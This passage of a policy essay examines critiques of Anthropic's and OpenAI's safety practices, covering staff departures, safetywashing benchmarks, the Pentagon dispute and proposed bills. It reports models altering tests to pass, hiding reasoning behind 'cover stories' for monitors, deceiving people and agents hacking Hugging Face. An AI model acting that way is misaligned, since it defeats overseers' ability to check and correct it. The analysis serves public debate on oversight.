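Amodei told CNN on September 13, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He also said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, "We need to slow down." But in the essay he had published the day before, he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon, however, thought a temporary halt might be necessary and that the decision was not a company's to make. paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was fair at the time, though two months later Anthropic delayed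 training its next model.

Amodei and Coxon also disagreed about what Coxon's complaint was about. In September, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that description almost immediately.

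The posts support Coxon. He accused both companies by name, and one post was specifically about Anthropic, whose staff he described as "locked in a race to get there first". Amodei presented this as a complaint about the industry. That version has some basis in the *Axios* interview, where Coxon reported no misconduct at Anthropic and spoke mostly about competition. But Coxon was objecting to Anthropic's own decision to compete.

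### Benton on competition

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August and explained why on September 11 in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because it would lose too much by falling behind. He does not blame careless employees. He writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified of the systems they are building. They feel that they may take part in enormous harm if they stay, but that less conscientious people will replace them if they quit.

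By this argument, a lab can do too little testing even if nobody there is greedy or reckless. Suppose another month of testing would halve the chance that a new model causes a serious accident, from 4% to 2%, but cost the lab $1 billion in sales. If an accident would cost the public $100 billion and the lab $5 billion, the extra month prevents $2 billion of expected harm to the public but saves the lab only $100 million. A lab that counts only its own money will skip the extra month. Stronger competition makes this worse by raising the cost of the delay.

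A lab might respond that safety attracts customers, since businesses don't want software that breaks into other companies. This gives the lab a reason to prevent accidents its customers would notice, but less reason to prevent harm to strangers or accidents that nobody traces back to it.

Benton's factual evidence is mainly incidents that were already public. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had used deception on people on the internet during tests. He thinks it is "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic has not had an accident as severe as OpenAI's. That judgement deserves some weight because he worked on safety at Anthropic, but he names no near miss to support it. The incidents also fit Huang's explanation that the labs were bad at containment. To tell incompetence from haste, an outsider would need to know whether staff had asked for more time or better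 isolation and been refused.

Benton predicts much worse outcomes if nothing changes, and thinks AI systems could permanently disempower humanity within a few years. But his proposals are milder than Coxon's. He thinks just holding AI progress to its current rate could be a win while the labs are trying to speed it up. He believes people can build the technical means to do this, but still need political will and legal protection for companies that jointly restrain themselves.

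Benton doubts that the political will can develop while outsiders can't see what the labs are doing. He writes that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving and how close they are to AI that improves itself, and he wants stricter reporting of accidents and near misses. He also wants safety frameworks to meet minimum standards, which California's law doesn't set, and independent assessors to check compliance. Benton has since joined METR, where he makes the case for outside checks.

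These proposals have an advantage over a ban, because someone who doubts the forecasts can still support them. Disclosure would help show whether the labs are as careful as they say, and if they are not, the public would learn that in time to object.

### Soares's argument

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who posts as So8res, published the most systematic case against Anthropic on November 19. He starts from what the company's leaders say they believe, so his argument doesn't depend on readers sharing his own view of the danger. It has four premises:

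1. The leaders of AI companies admit a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity.
2. They justify building them anyway on the ground that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors.
3. Anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances that supposedly make it necessary.
4. Anthropic is not doing that.

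So8res concludes that Anthropic is failing by its own standards, but he does not claim that building the technology is wrong in itself. He says he has no confident answer when asked whether it is moral to build something lethal because others would build it worse.

The first two premises are fairly well supported in Anthropic's case. Hubinger gave his number publicly, and Amodei agreed with most of what Coxon said, though he avoided Cooper's question. Coxon, who had no reason to flatter the company, described its reasoning much as Soares does.

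The third premise is a moral claim, and a good one if "everything" has a sensible limit. If a demolition firm agrees to blast rock beside an occupied block of flats, its manager might say that the owner will go ahead regardless and that any other firm would use more explosive. This is a decent excuse only while the owner can't be stopped. It fails if the manager could call the city inspector and doesn't, and it looks even worse if the firm earns a fortune from the job.

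But the manager doesn't have to do things that would achieve nothing, such as resigning when a worse firm would take over. Similarly, Soares's premise can't require Anthropic to bankrupt itself if that wouldn't slow the race. It does require the company to do whatever would help, even when that hurts its profits.

Anthropic can answer that leading the race is the best way to change it. Amodei calls this the "race to the top", in which one company shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for everyone. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's claim that this is "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic of the company, concedes in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that commercial success helps Anthropic influence policy and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

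This reply can be used to excuse almost anything profitable, because every new customer adds to Anthropic's influence. So the fourth premise depends on how Anthropic uses that influence. The table lists the sacrifices Amodei cited in his October reply to Nathan Calvin and how each affected the race.

| What Anthropic did | Effect on the race |
|---|---|
| Supported California's SB 53 and argued for a stronger version | Some. The law binds rivals too, but lets each lab weaken its own framework. |
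| Supported controls on exports to China | May slow Chinese labs. Does nothing to slow American ones. |
| Refused to sell to companies based in China | Little, since they can use other models. |
| Held back Mythos | Little. It limited misuse of Anthropic's own model. |
| Built strict filters against biological misuse | Little directly, though rivals could copy them. |
| Fought the US Defense Department | Little. The dispute concerned how the military could use the company's models. |
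| Put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund | None directly. |

Several of these were expensive. Constantin (2026), in *"I take responsibility"*, reports that Amodei said Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, a long time in a market where rivals constantly release new models. But most of the list concerns how Anthropic runs its own business, while Soares asks what the company has done about the race that it says leaves it no choice.

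Some of the actions on Calvin's list probably made the race faster, including a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Calvin also said that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Amodei answered that these actions were ordinary business and predated his call for labs to slow down. That is a fair answer to a charge of hypocrisy about the September essay, but a weak one to Soares, who objects to a company treating the race as ordinary business when its leaders think it might kill everyone.

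Anthropic's political actions had the most potential to change the AI race. Amodei publicly called for a slowdown, which most chief executives in his position would not do. But safety advocates found the company's draft federal bill far too mild. Writing the bill took Anthropic little effort, and proposing a stronger one would have been among the easiest ways to act on its beliefs.

So Anthropic has not done everything it could, and Soares's fourth premise is true. The more serious accusation, that the company isn't really trying, doesn't follow from the record. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. In his view, Anthropic looks good to people who think its methods, applied with enough care, can solve the problem, and bad to people who think the problem is much harder.

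The day before Soares published, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement that made a blunter version of his charge. The statement, timed for Anthropic's stock market launch, says the company warns of self-improving AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first".

CA23 raises a more practical problem with Anthropic's strategy, which it describes as building the most capable AI the company can control, then pausing and spending its lead over rivals on alignment research. The lead will probably be less than a month, in which case Anthropic would have sped up the race for years to gain a few weeks of safety work. The strategy makes more sense if the labs agree to pause together, because Anthropic would then not need a lead. That is another reason for Anthropic to put more effort into politics than into winning the race.

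### The unreleased models

On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an *Axios* article based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than anything they have released. According to the article, many employees no longer believe that these models can be released safely. Some think researchers will solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

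One of the two technical difficulties the sources describe comes from reinforcement learning. If a lab rewards a model when its code passes a set of tests, the model might write good code or find a way to alter the tests. If the reward depends only on the final score, training reinforces both behaviors. A more capable model finds more ways to cheat, including some that bypass safety guardrails.

Labs have relied on models writing out their reasoning step by step, so that a monitor can catch a bad plan before the model acts on it. According to Mills, the newest internal models show less of their reasoning, and some give a "cover story" to satisfy the monitor. Punishing bad reasoning whenever it appears could make this worse, because a model can avoid the punishment by dropping the plan or by not writing it down.

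If the sources work with these models, they know about the cheating and the cover stories firsthand, and their accounts are the most valuable part of the article. The accounts are also hard to check, because some sources were outside the two companies, the article does not say how many employees it means by "many", and readers cannot see how often the models behaved this way. The sources' fear that executives will choose profits over safety is a prediction, although employees know their executives better than most people do.

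Some people inside and outside the labs have suggested keeping the most powerful models for internal use. This would stop criminals from using them, but it would not prevent accidents like the Hugging Face hack. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

Internal use would also worsen the problem Benton worries about. Once a lab releases a model, customers and independent researchers find faults that the lab missed or did not mention. If a lab keeps its strongest models internal, the public depends on the lab's own reports and on employees who are willing to talk.

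### The right to warn

Employees have complained for years that speaking out is too risky. On June 4, 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter, which some signed anonymously. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* quotes their claim that the companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have "only weak obligations" to tell governments and none to tell the public. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because they protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

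The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who go public after other routes fail. Its signatories accepted that employees should use the anonymous route first if one existed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members, and that it had to protect its technology from leaks that might help hostile countries. A hotline run by the company does not meet the request for a route to regulators and an independent organisation.

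California's SB 53 has since met some of these demands. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and does not cover disclosures to the press or the public.

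Staff have also become more willing to criticize their employers openly. Hubinger agreed in public, under his own name, that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, and he still led alignment science there afterwards. But staff can still express an opinion more easily than they can disclose something the public doesn't know. Neither Coxon nor Benton revealed a confidential test result or a specific, previously unknown safety failure. The people who described the unreleased models to Mills came closer, but they spoke anonymously. California's law would probably not protect a pretraining researcher like Coxon if he published such a result, and it would protect a safety researcher like Benton only if he reported the result to the authorities or inside the company.

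## Who should choose the risks and the limits

Some critics object to a lab deciding which harms to test for and how much risk everyone else should accept, even when they trust its motives and competence. The lab would still be making those decisions if it tested its models thoroughly, kept all its promises and let its staff speak freely.

### The harms the frameworks leave out

*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the labs' frameworks as major AI companies' first public plans for managing catastrophic risk. Many harms fall outside that focus. For example, a model that marked down job applicants because of their race would not cross any threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, even if thousands of employers used it.

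This complaint grew louder in September 2026, when the heads of the labs called for a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that presenting a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption means asking people to ignore data centers and the use of AI in war. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, an interview by Goodman (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru said she wanted the companies held liable under existing laws and called their proposals "a ploy for regulatory capture".

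These harms are real, but it is harder to show that talk of catastrophe distracts people from them. Good evidence would be a lab moving staff from work on discrimination to work on bioweapons, or legislators dropping a privacy bill to make room for one on extinction. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent the extreme ones. A duty to report accidents, for instance, would cover both a chatbot that gave a patient dangerous advice and an agent that escaped from a sandbox. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the campaign group Fight for the Future calls for strict rules on both kinds of harm.

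The labs reply, correctly, that other policies cover other harms. Anthropic trains Claude to behave well, runs software that detects harmful use of its commercial models, and has a usage policy that lists what customers may not do. But a usage policy mainly binds the customer, while a safety framework can stop the lab from releasing a model. A critic worried about discrimination could reasonably ask why evidence of it should never delay a release.

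Deciding how far to widen the frameworks is difficult. On a simple view, AI safety includes any research that aims to reduce harm from AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds this view in tension with the field's tendency to describe its goal in terms of future catastrophes and with the growing perception that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. *Risk of What* supports extending safety assessments to non-physical harms but not to systemic harms, because assessing systemic harms would overstretch engineers' methods. A lab can test whether a chatbot encourages users to starve themselves, but it has no comparable test for whether a chatbot will weaken democracy over ten years.

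A wider scope might also make agreement easier. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* points out that societies can agree that financial models should resist manipulation and that self-driving cars should obey speed limits, even if they never agree on the probability of extinction.

### How safe is safe enough?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, think the labs have also abandoned established safety engineering. They call this "safety revisionism" in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), arguing that the labs borrow terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but drop the requirements that made those terms meaningful.

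In their account, engineers start with a risk threshold, a level of risk above which somebody must act. Society sets this threshold through legislators, regulators and experts. Engineers must then show that a particular system, used in a particular setting, stays below it. One common scale grades safety functions by how often they may fail when needed, from up to once in ten times at the loosest level to once in 10,000 at the strictest.

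The labs' capability thresholds, by contrast, set no limit on how likely a disaster may be once safeguards are in place. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" because the labs do not quantify these claims or define their terms precisely. They also object that Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to help set a target, when a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets an existing one.

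Setting a numerical risk limit takes more than technical skill. If a model creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000 Americans, the expected toll is 50 deaths a year, or about 0.15 per million people. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths per million people a year, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. The model's risk is hundreds of times below that limit, yet many people would refuse to accept a 1% annual chance of such an attack.

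Starr's distinction between individual and societal risk explains the conflict. Individual risk is a person's chance of dying in a given year, while societal risk is the chance of a single event that kills many people. Democracies weigh both, and no experiment can determine how much weight each should get. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. A lab that also decides how much risk is acceptable goes beyond that job, however good its measurements are.

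The rest of the engineering argument is less convincing for general-purpose models. Khlaaf and Myers West compare AI with aviation, where regulators approve each aircraft design against specific requirements instead of certifying vehicles in general. That is a good reason to test a medical chatbot as a medical device. But a model that can help someone make a virus can do so through almost any product built on it, so testing each product separately could miss the main danger.

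The two researchers reply that misuse is an old problem, distinct from safety, and that fears about autonomous AI are speculative. They wrote this in April 2025, before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. They define safety as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way, and the hack was a clear failure by that definition. The hack doesn't establish that AI could cause human extinction, and according to AI Now Institute's *Press* page, Khlaaf was still calling such claims unsubstantiated in *WIRED* in November 2026.

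A lab could also object that nobody has the data to support a precise failure rate. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times, but a new model has no track record and its attackers adapt, so a published figure might only look scientific. Still, a public body could set the acceptable level of risk now and leave the labs to prove that they meet it, and the public would at least know if they couldn't.

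### Safetywashing

Critics use "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for work that appears to make AI safer but does little to do so. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applies the term to the first international AI safety summit. It argues that the labs' methods focus on making a model's output more acceptable and have little to do with safety engineering. It quotes Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron.

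Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave the word a narrower, testable meaning, in which a developer safetywashes when it presents an improvement in a model's general ability as progress on safety. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of general ability, then checked whether the more capable models also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

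| Safety benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| TAP | Resists automated attempts to defeat its training | −42.8% |
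| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA track general ability at least as closely as an ordinary test of it does. A lab could raise its score on either by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues found this problem in about half of the benchmarks they studied. They also found that Google DeepMind had cited one part of a bias test as a measure of safety, although that part mostly tracks ability.

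The objection is to a lab taking credit for safety work that it didn't do. A high correlation doesn't show that the lab meant to mislead anyone, or that the benchmark is worthless, since people benefit when a model stops repeating misconceptions, whatever the cause. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

The results are less damaging to the safety frameworks than the word "safetywashing" suggests. The frameworks rely on tests of dangerous abilities, and a more capable model looks worse on those, so a lab can't pass them just by scaling up. But the three main bias tests had low correlations with general ability, so a lab can't justify leaving bias out of its framework by saying that bias scores merely reflect how capable a model is.

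Tests can also reassure people more than they should. Spelda and Stritecky argue in *Security practices in AI development* (2025) that the labs' safety claims became acceptable because of the practices built around tools such as red-teaming, not because of what the tools can do. They say these practices support the commercial development of systems that developers can only test imperfectly.

### Karpf's case against self-regulation

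In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published on September 17, Dave Karpf (2026) argues that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, should not shape the rules for his own industry. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei means what he says. But he thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

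Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic had agreed to admit. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it, and that they matter because the government can impose heavy fines. He expects that without that power behind them, the evaluators will end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

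Pay makes the problem worse. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If the evaluators earn as much, he expects the money to come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees doing the same work beside them, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He concludes that the evaluators will either move into the industry or be outmatched by it.

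A government could resolve this dilemma by charging every lab a fee and using it to pay evaluators well, so that no lab could cut off their salaries. This solution supports Karpf's larger point, because only a public authority could make every lab pay. But Karpf goes too far when he says that Anthropic has supported only regulation that gives it an advantage, since the Massachusetts bill it endorsed would have exposed it to lawsuits. Karpf himself reports that Amodei wanted outside evaluation to become mandatory for every frontier lab. The two men disagree more about who should design the rules than about whether the state should be involved.

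Some conservatives distrust the evaluators on political grounds. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares them to the experts who advised social media companies on disinformation, and describes both groups as partisans posing as neutral. It attacks METR partly because its chief executive has supported open borders. Her views on immigration have no bearing on whether METR's tests are sound. But if evaluators are to have power over what companies release, it is fair to ask who appoints them and who can remove them.

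The US government has been reluctant to choose the risks and limits itself. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reported the vice-president's remark in September. A few weeks later, President Trump called on the industry to police itself, and KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* described founders and investors who were delighted. A lab can fairly say that it has to make these decisions because nobody else will, but this reason for having the power doesn't show that the lab should keep it.

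Pope Leo XIV reached the opposite conclusion from Trump. On October 30 he told a group of AI scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News, 2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. If he is right, another framework from a lab will not meet that need.

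### When a government rejects a company's limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a hard case for anyone who wants public institutions to decide, because the government overruled a company that was asking for more caution. Most of the facts are undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

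On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on Claude. Otherwise, he would label the company a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier over dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company.

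Anthropic's reasons were partly technical, since it thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so requiring surveillance to be lawful was not a sufficient limit. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The restrictions were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see directly how the military used Claude.

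The Pentagon's strongest argument is that a commander who relies on a tool needs to know that its maker won't interfere in the middle of an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed to Anthropic's ability to alter Claude's guardrails and weights. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Thayer makes a similar case for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates too much uncertainty.

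Two courts reached different results under different laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. Lin thought the government's behaviour did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he called it a threat, and officials kept negotiating with the company afterwards.

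On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. It read a broader 2018 law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, with or without bad intent. The majority wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In the majority's view, it didn't matter that Anthropic had no remote off switch, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military needs new versions. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

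Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the law such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers deception and subversion but not a supplier that openly enforces its conditions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* page listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it.

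Henderson's worry extends beyond the military. Every lab retrains its models, and none can fully predict them. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. If retraining and unpredictability can make a company a security risk, the government could use the label against almost any lab, and would be most likely to use it against one that refused a government request. Labs would then have a reason to drop safeguards that an official disliked.

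Someone who thinks companies lack the authority to decide for everyone doesn't have to side with the Pentagon. Anthropic was refusing to sell its product for two purposes, and the Pentagon could buy from its competitors. Refusing a sale exercises much less power than releasing a dangerous model, which exposes people to risks they never agreed to. The refusal would be more troubling if every capable lab imposed the same ban, because private companies would then be setting military policy together. Lin also noted that nobody questioned the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, and the dispute was about whether it could also punish Anthropic.

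Congress should decide how far the government may use AI to watch Americans and when a machine may kill. A law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, whereas Anthropic's contract protected Americans only while the Pentagon used Claude.

### Public pressure and the bills in Congress

Some public pressure on the labs has come from organised meetings. A People's AI Assembly drew a crowd that spilled onto the balconies to hear New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, the former antitrust chief Lina Khan, and writers including Naomi Klein and Arundhati Roy. The AI Now Institute lists an October report on the assembly titled *Who will get to define the danger?* The institute's Alli Finn made a related complaint about a proposed AI pledge for the COP31 climate summit. The pledge set no concrete climate targets and let signatories choose their own steps. "We can't trust them to grade their own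 homework," Finn said.

Elections are an imprecise guide to what people think of safety protocols. The newsletter *Blood in the Machine* announced after the November midterms that Americans had voted down "data centers, AI and oligarchy", but someone might vote against a data center because of electricity bills or noise and have no opinion on whether OpenAI should judge its own models.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. It is useful to compare them with the draft that Anthropic circulated in October and later promised to revise.

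| Proposal | Who decides whether to release a model | Other main provisions | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | The lab, unless the regulator blocks the model | No binding federal safety standards | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | The regulator, which must approve an advanced model first | Federal evaluations | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The lab, unless the regulator blocks the model | Government evaluators inside labs; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Stronger ones survive |
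| Anthropic's draft (October version) | The lab, unless the government finds a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe | Independent evaluators, whom the labs may pay | Overrides some |

The MONITOR Act would do the most to change who decides whether a model is released. A lab would have to persuade the regulator before releasing an advanced model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the regulator would have to step in to stop a release. This difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is. Requiring approval before release would not by itself prevent an accident during testing, like the Hugging Face hack.

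The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing Karpf's criticism, because its evaluators would work for the government. Its liability rule could also help victims of harms far smaller than a catastrophe, such as a company hacked by an escaped agent. But most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months, a long time at the current pace of AI development, and only one Republican supports it.

All three proposals would give the new powers to the Commerce Department, which answers to the president. In February the president ordered every federal agency to drop a company that had refused the Pentagon's terms, and Judge Lin took six months to reach her final ruling. A government with the power to block dangerous models could also use it to block a harmless model from a lab it wanted to punish. Congress could reduce that risk by making the regulator publish its tests and reasons, and by giving labs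 a fast appeal to the courts.

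## How the labs defend their protocols and what they have changed

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December, so the labs were still setting their own limits. Two of their leaders, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, spent the autumn of 2026 calling for slower progress or agreed limits, and both their companies stopped some work. The two men disagree with their critics mainly about how much one company can achieve by stopping.

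### The argument from competition

In July, more than a thousand lab employees warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter that Klein later cited to Huang, that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research. They said new models might then improve faster than people can learn to understand or control them, and that society may need "the option to buy time". But each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the technical tools or the institutions to slow everyone down at once.

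The signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. They don't call for an immediate slowdown, and they promise nothing on behalf of their employers. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government.

Some of the signatories could slow a lab themselves, including Amodei, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, wrote "If only there was someone who could do something about it" in response to Altman's call for limits on AI in November.

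The executives can answer that slowing one company is different from slowing AI. Amodei estimates that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a careful lab leads by three months and stops for nine, a rival has the strongest model for the last six of those months, and the careful lab's safeguards protect only the people who use its weaker model. The careful lab also loses its best research material, because the newest ways for AI to go wrong appear in the newest models.

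This is a strong argument against a long pause by one lab but a weak one against a short pause. If the lab in the example stopped for two months, it would still be ahead when it resumed. The argument also assumes that the rivals are less careful, a claim every lab can make about the others.

Amodei's "race to the top" gives a leading lab another reason to keep going, and in his November essay he explained one way it works. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that a leading lab draws its rivals into a faster race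 towards superintelligence while improving their safety practices, which does more harm than good if even the best lab's standards are far too low.

Amodei concedes in a footnote that a lab can still influence the others, though less powerfully, when it isn't in the lead. A lab that paused and fell to second place would therefore lose some of its influence but not all of it.

### Amodei's three steps

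In his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for deciding that AI companies must slow down. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face hack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents with the same disregard for limits could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

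He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab admits embedded evaluators, who can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally risky for competitors, so they would need the government's support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, while facing up to how hard it would be to verify.

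Amodei also said he did not want a slowdown in 2023, when others proposed one, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, which would have left researchers little to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in interesting ways, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research on them, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

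His account of 2023 is reasonable for alignment research. But governments could have used those years to write laws, train inspectors and negotiate with China, none of which requires a deceptive model to study. Work on the tools the July signatories were asking for could also have started three years earlier.

### Why the rules keep changing

The labs also defend rewriting their own frameworks on the grounds that they often discover what a model can do only after training it, whereas an aircraft engineer knows what a wing has to do before anyone builds it. A lab that had promised never to change its 2023 tests would now be testing for some of the wrong things. OpenAI says rigorous safety cases are hard to write for AI because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability", and it expects its guidelines to change as it learns. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*,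 expects the next stage of progress to bring important new abilities but admits that he doesn't know what they will be.

That is a good reason to let labs change their tests but a poor reason to let them weaken a promise about what they will do when a model fails a test, because new knowledge about models doesn't usually reduce the need for adequate safeguards. A lab could revise its tests freely but let an outside body veto any change that loosens its obligations. The frameworks do not work this way, so a reader has to judge each revision separately, as with Anthropic's repeated changes to its automated-research threshold.

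### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Between August and November the two labs did more than revise documents.

| Date (2026) | Lab | Change |
|---|---|---|
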